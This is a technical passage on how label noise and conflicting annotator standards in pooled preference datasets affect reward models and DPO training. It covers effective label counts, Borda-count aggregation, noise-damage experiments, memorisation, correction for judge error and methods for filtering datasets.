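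They also simulated classification with 12 datasets, which ranged from 20 examples with 0.1% noise to 5,000 examples with 50% noise. The best classifier was trained on the eight cleanest datasets, which had up to 10% noise, and it was wrong on 1.8% of new cases. Adding the dataset of 1,500 examples with 20% noise made it worse.

Choosing datasets by effective label count would instead have meant including those with 20% and 30% noise, because the count rises from about 2,970 with eight datasets to 3,490 with ten. The results probably differ because the simulation's correct labels followed a fixed rule, so the correct choice was never uncertain, whereas the formula assumes that even flawless labels are nearly evenly split.

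Mistakes remove more information when the right answer is obvious, because clean labels then vary little and mistakes add variation. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2, so that annotators who make no mistakes choose the better one 88% of the time. A mistake rate of 10% then leaves 43% of the information about the gap, compared with 64% when the answers are close, and a mistake rate of 40% leaves 1.7%, compared with 4%. These losses occur even if the training method knows the mistake rate. If all pairs had this gap, source A would carry as much information as about 4,300 clean labels, and the unweighted pool as much as about 2,400. Mixing in B therefore loses nearly half of A's information, compared with a sixth when all pairs are close.

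### Two flawless sources with different standards

Criteria conflict also adds to a pool's noise rate. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of labels from two sources. Neither source makes mistakes by its own standard, but the two standards agree on only 70% of pairs. By the first source's standard, all of its own labels are right and 30% of the second source's labels are wrong, so the pool has a noise rate of 15%. The noise rate is also 15% by the second source's standard, but the wrong labels are then those from the first source.

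If each source also mislabels 10% of pairs, a label from the second source contradicts the first source's standard when the standards agree and the annotator makes a mistake (0.7 × 0.1), or when the standards conflict and the annotator does not make a mistake (0.3 × 0.9). This happens for 34% of the second source's labels. Averaging that with the first source's 10% error rate gives a noise rate of 22% for the pool.

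The 22% noise rate is an average over two kinds of pairs. The rate is still 10% where the standards agree but 50% where they disagree, so the labels on disputed pairs carry no information about either standard. In a pool of 20,000 pairs, the 14,000 undisputed pairs provide about 9,000 effective labels and the 6,000 disputed pairs provide none. Applying the formula to a uniform 22% rate would give only about 6,300. A model trained on this pool should therefore learn what the two standards share better than the average noise rate suggests, but learn nothing about how to settle the conflict.

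The outcome on disputed pairs depends on the size of each source. If the second source is twice as large as the first, 63% of the labels on those pairs contradict the first standard. In the earlier example, with sources of 10,000 and 50,000 pairs, the figure is 77%. In both cases, the larger source's standard determines the outcome on every disputed pair, whether or not the developer intended this.

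### Why more data cures some flips and not others

Suppose flawless annotators prefer the short answer 80% of the time on some class of pairs. If mistakes flip 20% of all labels at random, the short answer still receives a majority of the labels, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If something about this class of pairs causes annotators to flip 60% of the labels, the short answer receives only 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, and the preference is reversed. Annotators who overlook a certain kind of factual error could produce such flips, as could a judge model strongly biased toward long answers.

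More labels make a learner more certain of whatever the data show. With 11 labels, a majority vote finds the true preference 90% of the time under the random flips and 34% of the time under the systematic ones. With 101 labels, the figures are above 99.9% and about 11%. With 1,001 labels, the vote is almost certain to be right under the random flips and wrong under the systematic ones.

A source can have a low overall noise rate even if most pairs of one kind are mislabeled. If that kind makes up a tenth of the source and has a noise rate of 60%, while the other pairs have a noise rate of 5%, the overall rate is 10.5%. That is low for a preference dataset, but a model trained on it would learn the wrong order for a tenth of the pairs. To find the problem, an audit has to sample each kind of pair separately and compare their noise rates.

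Mixing can help here, because the size-weighted average applies to each class of pairs separately. Adding a second source of equal size with a 10% noise rate on the affected class would lower that class's rate from 60% to 35%. The short answer would then receive 59% of the labels, which restores the right order. This works only if the second source doesn't have the same error, which it would if the same judge model had labelled both sources.

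The distinction between random and systematic flips also matters in theory. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) analyses a classifier trained on many noisy labels and a small audited set of clean ones. As the audited set grows, the error from estimating the noise shrinks quickly if the chance of a flip depends only on the true label, but much more slowly if the chance varies from example to example. In the second case, the size of the audited set limits the final accuracy, however many noisy labels the developer adds.

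Crammer and colleagues bound the error of a model trained on sources that label by different rules. Its error by the target standard is at most the error of the best available model, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate, plus twice the size-weighted average of the sources' disagreement with the target. The last term does not shrink. For the two flawless sources above, it is 2 × 15% = 30%, which is an upper limit, not a prediction. Their follow-up, *Learning from Multiple Sources*, uses estimates of how much sources differ to choose separate training data for each source's model, so no single compromise standard is needed.

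### What a reward model learns from hidden differences

In a pooled dataset, the model's input usually doesn't include the standard used for each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the labels but isn't part of the model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, instructions and mood.

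"Distributional Preference Learning" (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it is preferred in a randomly chosen label, averaged over the answers it could be compared with. The trained reward model ranks answers by Borda count, provided that the training data is unlimited and compares all pairs of answers equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

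Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer about the necklace. Those who rank them short, medium, long provide 60% of the labels, and those who rank them medium, long, short provide the other 40%. The short answer gets 60% of the labels against each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. The medium answer gets 40% against the short answer and 100% against the long one, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although a majority prefers the short answer to either alternative.

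If the developer removes the long answer from the dataset, the short one wins. The order the model learns for two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to include, even if nobody made a mistake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failure and cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endlessly many answers and keeps changing as developers collect more data. Preference datasets also often have only two answers to each prompt. For such a prompt, the Borda count reduces to majority rule, and other answers can affect the result only through what the model generalises from similar prompts.

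The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each annotator cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten. Including the information would benefit users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels would be against it.

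Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with hidden context, the trained order matches the order of average benefit if each answer's deviation from its average is independent and follows the same distribution, as it would for ordinary slips of judgement. Without that condition, no method can always recover the order of average benefit from pairwise labels alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which the pooled labels split evenly on every pair although one answer has a clearly higher average reward than the rest.

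Information that the labels lack has to come from another kind of data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of annotators in a pool requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time annotators take to choose, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. The method recovers the population's average preference under a linear model of preferences. Its tests used synthetic data and a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, not comparisons of language-model answers.

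Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a real conflict between objectives using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They trained a reward model on each half and one on both, then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher on 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 4%, and the combined model on 25%. The combined model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on 68% of pairs, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model.

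They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and used them to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. It was 0.89 for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for the two combined. Mistakes also lower r², but mixing two sources with the same standard should give a value roughly between theirs. A combined value well below both therefore suggests criteria conflict, and a developer can check for this without collecting new labels. A variant of these models that used the low end of each answer's score distribution ranked the harmful response higher on only 13% of the jailbreak prompts, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66%.

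### When each standard comes with its own prompts

Recording each label's source and giving it to the model as an input may not be enough to remove the noise. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows why, using HH-RLHF. The annotators who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The objective therefore influenced both the prompts and the labels, which statisticians call *confounding*. A model trained on this data has few or no examples of helpfulness annotators judging harmful requests, so it can't easily separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the prompt.

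To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset in which every pair has synthetic labels for both objectives. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs, split equally between the objectives, and varied the share of pairs in which the prompt type matched the objective. At 50%, prompt type and objective are unrelated, while 100% reproduces the original dataset. All their models received the objective as an input. The simplest model appended it to its representation of the text. The most elaborate had a separate output for each objective and a training penalty for encoding the prompt type in its internal representation.

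| Prompts matching the objective in training | Simple model, matching test pairs | Simple model, other test pairs | Elaborate model, matching test pairs | Elaborate model, other test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As prompts and objectives became more closely matched, accuracy on matching pairs rose and accuracy on the others fell almost to chance. A developer who tested only on pairs held out from the original sources would see only the rise. Once the match was complete, the more complex model lost its advantage on the other pairs, because its training data no longer contained examples that could separate the influence of the prompt from that of the objective.

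More varied data did help. When a tenth of the training pairs broke the link between prompt and objective, accuracy on the other test pairs rose by 5 points for the elaborate model but only 1 for the simple model. A developer with two sources could add this variety by having annotators label some of each source's prompts under the other source's instructions, on a larger scale than an audit needs. The experiment used small networks on top of a fixed language model, and even its best accuracy was below 70%, so the gains could differ for a reward model trained in full.

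## Testing what label noise costs the trained model

An effective label count measures how much information a dataset holds, but not how much noise worsens the trained model's answers. To measure that effect, researchers reverse the labels on a known share of pairs, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. Repeating this at several flip rates gives a curve of win rate against noise.

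### The damage curve for DPO

Gao and colleagues describe their curves as the first to relate alignment performance to noise rates across several kinds of noise. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, separately for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue. For each task, they used the fine-tuned model to generate eight answers to every prompt and grouped these at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the three noise models described earlier, at rates from 5% to 50%, taking the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They then trained T5-Large on the labels with DPO and repeated the experiments 5 to 10 times. They used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO and determine which were better.

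Adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons on both tasks. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won fewer than half, so training had made it worse.

The study's most quoted result, a 30-point loss from 10 more points of noise, therefore applies only at the steep end of the curve. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites it without that condition. A developer whose pool goes from 15% to 25% noise should expect a much smaller loss, if the curve applies to that model at all.

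The effective label count from the previous section may explain the shape. With a fixed number of pairs, raising the noise rate from 10% to 20% leaves 56% of the effective labels. Going from 30% to 40% leaves only 25%, and going from 40% to 50% leaves none. The count may also explain why training could still help at 45%. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training entries in the Reddit preference data, they had about 370,000 pairs, equivalent to about 3,700 clean pairs at 45% noise. A developer with 5,000 pairs at the same noise rate would have the equivalent of 50.

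The three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates, but at the top of the range they were nearly identical. Gao and colleagues had to set the temperature of the stochastic noise and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to 100 to reach a noise rate of 50%, which makes almost every label a coin flip, as random noise does at that rate. The similarity at low and middle rates is more informative because the three kinds of noise flip the labels of different pairs there.

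Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage with stronger regularisation. Raising β, which keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries further. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse. Removing pairs with a small score gap helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise but not against random flips.

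The same reward model defined the true labels and judged the results, so the only label errors were those the researchers added, and the judge was always right by that model's standard. In experiments on real preference data, the labels also contain errors that nobody added, and the judge can also be wrong.

### Plain DPO on real preference data

Three later papers flipped labels in existing datasets. Each proposes a more robust training method and uses plain DPO as a baseline, so they also show how DPO responds to flipped labels. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B and two larger models. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three random seeds for each flip rate. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using its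 safety labels.

The table gives the win rate of plain DPO, in percent, by the share of labels flipped.

| Source | Model | Data | Judge | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | Skywork reward model | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
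| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B | HH_Golden | DeepSeek-V3 | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | GPT-4o | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-4o | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

Win rates are not comparable between the papers because both the judges and the opponents differ. Xu and colleagues compared each model with its pre-DPO version, so a win rate below 50% means that training did harm. Luo and colleagues compared each model with one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so their curve starts at 50% by construction and a lower win rate means only that the flips did harm.

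The results of Luo and colleagues look most like the first part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The win rate falls by about 4 points for each of the first two steps and by 7 for the third. The 34.5% can be compared with a result from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which used the same starting model and the same kind of judge. In that paper, the model before preference training won only 21.6% of comparisons with one trained by DPO on unflipped UltraFeedback labels. The comparison is rough, because Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and Luo and colleagues for two, but it suggests that flipping 30% of the labels removed about half of the gain from preference training.

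On the safety data, flipping labels hardly changed the win rate, but it had little room to fall. A version of Pythia-2.8B with only supervised fine-tuning won 41.1% of its comparisons. DPO on the original labels added 3.2 points to that, and DPO with 30% flips added only 0.8. Liu and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, here the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer according to a safety classifier. It was 71% after supervised fine-tuning, 57% after DPO on the original labels and 69% after DPO with 30% flips. A second classifier gave lower rates of 26%, 19% and 25%. By either classifier, flipping 30% of the labels removed more than four fifths of the safety gain, which someone looking only at the win rate could have missed.

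### When the flips follow a rule

Xu and colleagues first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores were close. They then used a simulated noise model to assign each remaining pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of its answers, and flipped the label on every pair with a probability above 0.8. These flips are systematic rather than random because they reverse the label on every pair of a certain type, so more data will not average them out.

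DPO seems to have learned these flips almost as well as the correct labels. On HH_Golden, the model trained without flips ordered 98.9% of clean test pairs correctly. If DPO had learned the reversed type as thoroughly as the rest, and that type were as common in the test set as in training, accuracy would have fallen to about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The measured accuracies were 94%, 84%, 73% and 59%. For UltraFeedback, the same calculation gives 65%, 61%, 57% and 54%, compared with measured accuracies of 62%, 59%, 55% and 52%.

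On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell until 20% of the labels were flipped, then rose by 8 points with more flips, even though accuracy kept falling. With 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Different types of pairs could have been flipped at different noise levels, or the flips could have trained the model to do something the judge scores highly, such as writing longer answers. Whatever the cause, a single win-rate curve can mislead readers about how much the flipped labels harmed the model.

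On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%, so training left the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues' finding that training helps even at 45% noise evidently doesn't hold in every setting. The two answers in an HH_Golden pair come from different distributions, which makes most pairs easy to order. Once a model favours the right answer by a reward gap of 5, DPO gives a correct label a weight of 0.007 and a reversed one 0.993, about 150 times as much. The few reversed labels could then account for most of each update.

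When Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three epochs, the 30% of pairs with the strongest gradients in each batch supplied a growing share of the total gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or declined. They did not show that these pairs were mislabelled, and a difficult pair with a correct label would also have a strong gradient.

Mistral-7B also fell below 50% at both flip rates. Xu and colleagues give no result for this model with unflipped labels, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from the flips.

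### What reward models memorise

A large model can overfit a single wrong label, as discussed in earlier sections. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied memorisation directly, though not for wrong labels in particular. They trained the same reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, separately on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to its labelled order, minus the average from models not trained on it. If those averages are 90% and 30%, the score is 60 points.

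They did this for two datasets of human preferences: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and Community, with 137,000. High scores were rare, since the models ordered most pairs correctly without having seen them. The scores followed three patterns:

- The models memorised pairs on which people had a strong preference. A larger gap in the users' ratings raised the probability of the labelled order a good deal for pairs in the training data, but hardly at all for pairs left out. In PRISM the training loss used the size of the gap, which may explain part of the effect, but Community showed it too.
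- They memorised facts about how the dataset was made. In PRISM, the most important one was which of 21 language models had written each answer. In Community, it was whether a user came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education.
- They relied on simple rules, such as favouring the longer answer or the one that complied with the request, and memorised the exceptions. Pairs where people had preferred a brief answer or a refusal had high scores.

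The third pattern is the most relevant to wrong labels. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long answers, and the label on the necklace pair marks the short answer as preferred. The model will get the pair wrong if it hasn't been trained on it and right if it has, whether the label was a mistake or a considered judgement. A flipped label and a valid exception can therefore have the same memorisation score. Somebody has to read the answers to tell them apart, and a developer who just removed the most memorised pairs would lose both.

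The second pattern matters for mixing because sources usually differ in which models wrote the answers and who judged them, the same features that the reward models memorised. A reward model trained on a pool might identify a source from the style of its answers and reproduce that source's labels, including its errors. It would then score well on held-out pairs from the same sources. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on users or answering models absent from the training data.

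They also found tentative evidence of criteria conflict. In PRISM, pairs on politically charged topics, where the preferred answer depends on the user's own position, tended to have middling probabilities whether or not the models had trained on them. Their analysis shows only associations, and each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five models. They repeated the experiment with a larger model from the same family and got strongly correlated scores.

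### What these experiments leave open

Real datasets contain errors before anyone adds more. Cho and colleagues point out that the unflipped pairs in their own noise tests could include natural mistakes and ambiguous comparisons. If a dataset starts with a noise rate of ε₀ and a researcher flips a further share f at random, the actual noise rate is

ε = ε₀ + f(1 − 2ε₀).

If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of all labels raises the total noise to 26%, 32% or 38%. The run with no added flips is therefore already well along the curve, and the 30% run is close to the steep part. The effective label count still falls by a factor of (1 − 2f)² from its starting value, where f is the fraction flipped, so the experiment can measure the relative harm of extra flips but not how a model trained on clean labels would have done.

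The damage curves also keep the number of pairs fixed, whereas mixing changes size and noise together. In the earlier example, source A has 10,000 pairs with 10% noise, and adding source B makes a pool of 60,000 pairs with 35% noise. A fixed-size curve would predict the loss from a 25-point rise in noise, but the effective label counts, which fall only from 6,400 to 5,400, predict a much smaller loss. Gao and colleagues changed both size and noise in their filtering tests, and with stochastic or Gaussian noise, removing more than half of the pairs lowered the noise rate and raised the win rate. But those tests removed close pairs from one dataset rather than adding a noisier source, so they don't show which prediction is more accurate.

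These experiments also rarely combine kinds of noise, though a pool can contain both sloppy labels from one source and a judge model's bias from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves may not hold for such mixtures. Random flips are also a poor stand-in for conflicting criteria because they give the model no coherent alternative standard to learn. The rule-based flips of Xu and colleagues are closer to such a conflict, in which one source consistently labels certain types of pairs the opposite way from the other. In that experiment, the model learned the reversed order where the rule applied.

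### Leaving out one source at a time

A developer who sees a drop after mixing datasets can't assume that label noise caused it. A new source also brings new prompts and new answers, and it changes the length of training. Suppose there are three sources, with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 pairs. The following test separates these causes:

1. Match the sizes. The pool without its largest source has 30,000 pairs, so draw 30,000 pairs at random from the full pool and from each of the three pools that lack one source.
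2. Train a model on each of the four sets, with the same starting model, β and number of training steps. Repeat with at least five random seeds and a fresh draw of pairs each time, which makes 20 runs.
3. Compare each reduced-pool model directly with a full-pool model, on prompts that belong to none of the sources. Also measure how often each model orders a set of clean, human-labelled pairs correctly. The settled labels from the audit described earlier will serve if those pairs are kept out of training.
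4. If removing a source helps, put its pairs back with corrected labels and train again. In a draw of 30,000 from the full pool, the smallest source contributes about 5,000 pairs, so this is the number to relabel. If the model now does as well as it did without the source, the labels were at fault. If it still does worse, the prompts or answers are the more likely cause.
5. Train once more on everything, with and without the suspect source, at full size. The matched test shows whether the source's average pair is worse than the others', but a large source can be below average and still add information.

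Measuring the effect of label noise takes several seeds because results vary between training runs. In most of the DPO results that Luo and colleagues report, the standard deviation between seeds was 1 to 2 points of win rate. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two averages of three seeds has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. Five seeds reduce it to 2.2 and ten to 1.4. A single pair of runs can't establish a drop of 4 points, which is roughly what flipping 10% of labels at random caused in their experiment.

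If two sources conflict, removing one from the training data will improve accuracy by the other's standard and reduce it by the removed source's standard. The developer should therefore label the clean test set under each source's instructions and report both results. As in the audit, reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of pairs can reveal errors that don't show up in an average.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

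The judge that compares the trained models makes mistakes too. Let w be the share of prompts on which the first model's answer is truly better, and suppose the judge picks the worse answer with probability η, whichever model wrote it. The first model then wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = w(1 − η) + (1 − w)η = η + (1 − 2η)w.

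A true win rate of 60% appears as 56% when the judge errs on 20% of comparisons. The true rate equals (observed rate − η) / (1 − 2η), where η is the judge's error rate. If the Skywork judge erred on 20% of comparisons, the 34.5% that plain DPO scored with 30% of labels flipped would correspond to a true win rate of about 24%.

The correction also widens the margin of error. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval around an observed win rate near one half is about ±3 points, and dividing by 0.6 widens it to ±5. Judge errors reduce the effective number of test prompts by the same factor as annotator errors reduce the effective number of training labels at the same error rate. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 360 error-free ones.

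| Judge error | A true 60% reads as | Margin after correction, 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a margin of ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | ±3.1 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 58% | ±3.9 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 56% | ±5.2 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 54% | ±7.7 | 6,700 |

Suppose the model trained without source B beats the full-pool model on 54% of 1,000 prompts. Correcting for a judge error rate η of 20% raises the estimate to 57%, with an interval from 52% to 62%. An error in η changes the size of the estimated effect but not its direction, because an observed rate above 50% stays above 50% after correction for any η below one half. The interval reflects only the choice of prompts, and variation between seeds adds further uncertainty.

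The developer should estimate η on answers from the models under test. Two models trained on overlapping data often write similar answers, and a judge is likely to make more mistakes on these than on a benchmark's clear-cut pairs. A few hundred of the actual comparisons, labelled by people who don't know which model wrote which answer, give a usable estimate.

The human labels can also be used to check the assumption that the judge errs equally often in both directions. If the judge favours long answers and one model has learned from its source to write at length, the errors will mostly favour that model. The formula can't remove this bias, and adding prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain. The risk is greatest when the judge also labelled one of the sources, since a model trained on those labels will have learned the judge's preferences.

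Results from Cho and colleagues show that a model's win rate can depend heavily on the judge. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test set, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with their method beat one trained with plain DPO 77% of the time when the Skywork reward model was the judge, and 61% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Random judging errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so Claude's figure could be lower because it made more of them. Alternatively, Skywork's figure may be higher because it is biased towards some trait that the method encourages. Choosing between these explanations would require human labels for those 80 comparisons.

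## Choosing and weighting pairs from several datasets

A dataset that makes the trained model worse may still contain useful pairs. Instead of excluding the whole dataset, a developer can drop some of its pairs, give them less weight, or pay to have them relabeled. Each option requires a way to tell good pairs from bad ones. This is usually a second model, whose errors and biases then affect the training set.

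### Dropping pairs with a small score gap

In the experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues also tested a simple filter. For each pair, they converted the gap Δ between the true scores of the better and worse answers to a confidence σ(Δ), and kept the pair only if the confidence was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs, and they did not replace them.

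When the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, filtering at 0.8 raised the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate. Both kinds of noise mostly flip labels on close pairs, so removing close pairs removes many of the flips. At the setting that gives 20% stochastic noise on the Reddit summaries, a pair with a gap of 1.4 has an 18% chance of a wrong label, and pairs with larger gaps have a lower chance. The earlier threshold for adding a noisy source explains why such a large cut can help. If the clear pairs have a noise rate of 5%, adding unweighted pairs does harm once their noise rate exceeds 27.5%.

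The filter did not help against randomly flipped labels. It measures the distance between the two answers and ignores the label, while random noise flips the same share of labels however far apart the answers are. Filtering therefore left the noise rate unchanged and left fewer pairs to train on.

A threshold of 0.99, which requires a gap of 4.6, lowered the win rate for all three kinds of noise. Under stochastic and Gaussian noise, the remaining labels were mostly right, but there were too few of them. The remaining pairs were also the easiest, so they may teach a model little about finer distinctions.

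These results probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because the same reward model set the confidence and defined the true labels. Practitioners don't have a model that defines the true labels, so they must estimate confidence in other ways, for example from the spread of predictions among several reward models, and those estimates will contain errors.

If annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, a developer can remove close pairs without a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared 82,000 pairs for a reward model. NVIDIA dropped pairs from HelpSteer3 that annotators had rated as similar, reducing that dataset from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. It also built new pairs whose labels depend less on judgement. A stronger model answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, a weaker model answered the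 original, and NVIDIA labelled the weaker model's answer as preferred.

### Dropping pairs that contradict a reward model

A developer can instead drop every pair whose label contradicts a reward model. This catches random flips but also throws away correct labels. If a source has a noise rate of 20%, and the reward model is wrong on 25% of pairs, independently of the labels, the two disagree on 35 out of 100 pairs. The label is wrong in 15 of these and the reward model is wrong in the other 20, so the filter discards more correct labels than wrong ones.

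The filter still helps in this example. Only 5 of the 65 remaining labels are wrong, a noise rate of 8%, and the effective label count rises from 36 to about 47. Filtering would lower the count if the reward model were wrong on more than 34% of pairs. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it does not apply to a reward model trained on labels from the same judge.

Reversing the rejected labels instead of dropping them keeps every pair, but gives each one the reward model's label. In this example, the noise rate would rise from 20% to 25%. Reversal reduces noise only if the reward model is more accurate than the original labels.

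### A curated mixture of five datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* applied this kind of filter to five public datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. The researchers scored both answers in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. Its scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels in the first four datasets, and a larger share in the code dataset, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to see. Some of the mismatches are FsfairX's own errors, so the mismatch rate does not measure label noise alone.

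They also had a language model classify each prompt by task and rate its difficulty and how well it was written. Their first mixture kept pairs whose labels agreed with FsfairX and whose prompts were well written and not very easy. From what remained of each dataset, they removed the pairs whose preferred answers scored in the bottom quarter for the four general datasets and in the bottom four-fifths for the code dataset. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs.

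The table gives the average score on 14 benchmarks after DPO training.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First mixture | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information-seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

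On Llama, the first mixture was only 0.2 points better than TuluDPO, and putting back 20,000 pairs gained another 1.9 points. The strict filter had changed the mix of tasks. Compared with TuluDPO, the first mixture's share of information-seeking prompts was 20 percentage points lower, its share of reasoning prompts was 13 points lower, and it did worse on a test of following instructions. To fix this, the researchers added maths and code pairs that agreed with FsfairX, then 3,000 pairs with prompts of only average quality. A filter that scores pairs one at a time can therefore do harm that does not show in its scores, so a developer should compare the task mix before and after filtering.

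The final mixture, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first mixture had done worse than TuluDPO on two of them. UltraMix's gains don't measure the value of removing wrong labels, because the recipe also changed the prompts and drew on five sources, of which TuluDPO is only one. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so they don't show which answers people would prefer.

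### Keeping pairs on which several criteria agree

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, looked for pairs on which criteria conflict. UltraFeedback rates answers on several criteria, and they found explicit conflicts with the overall preference in nearly 30% of its pairs. They used these ratings to imitate a pool in which each pair has a label for just one criterion. Their method has four steps:

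1. Train a small reward model for each criterion on the pairs labelled by that criterion, with a correction for answer length.
2. For each pair, have the models for the other criteria score both answers. Take the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and scale it to lie between −1 and 1.
3. Add up these gaps and reverse the sign. The result is the pair's *preference divergence*, which is negative when the other criteria support the label and positive when they contradict it.
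4. Keep the pairs with the most negative values, and train on them with ordinary DPO.

They varied the level of conflict in the pool and trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the whole pool or 30% of it. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length. The model's win rate was 14.0% before preference training.

| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
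|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| A random 30% | 19.6% | 18.8% |
| 30% selected with a single reward model | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| 30% selected by preference divergence | 26.1% | 24.7% |

The extra conflict lowered performance by 4.7 points when the model was trained on all the data and by 1.4 points when the data was selected by divergence. Selection also reduced computing time from 34 GPU hours to 19, including the time to train the small reward models.

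At the higher conflict level, a random 30% of the pool scored 2.4 points higher than the whole pool. Based on the effective label count, the sample should have done worse, since it has fewer labels and about the same proportion of conflicts. Training longer on contradictory labels may itself hurt performance, though chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap.

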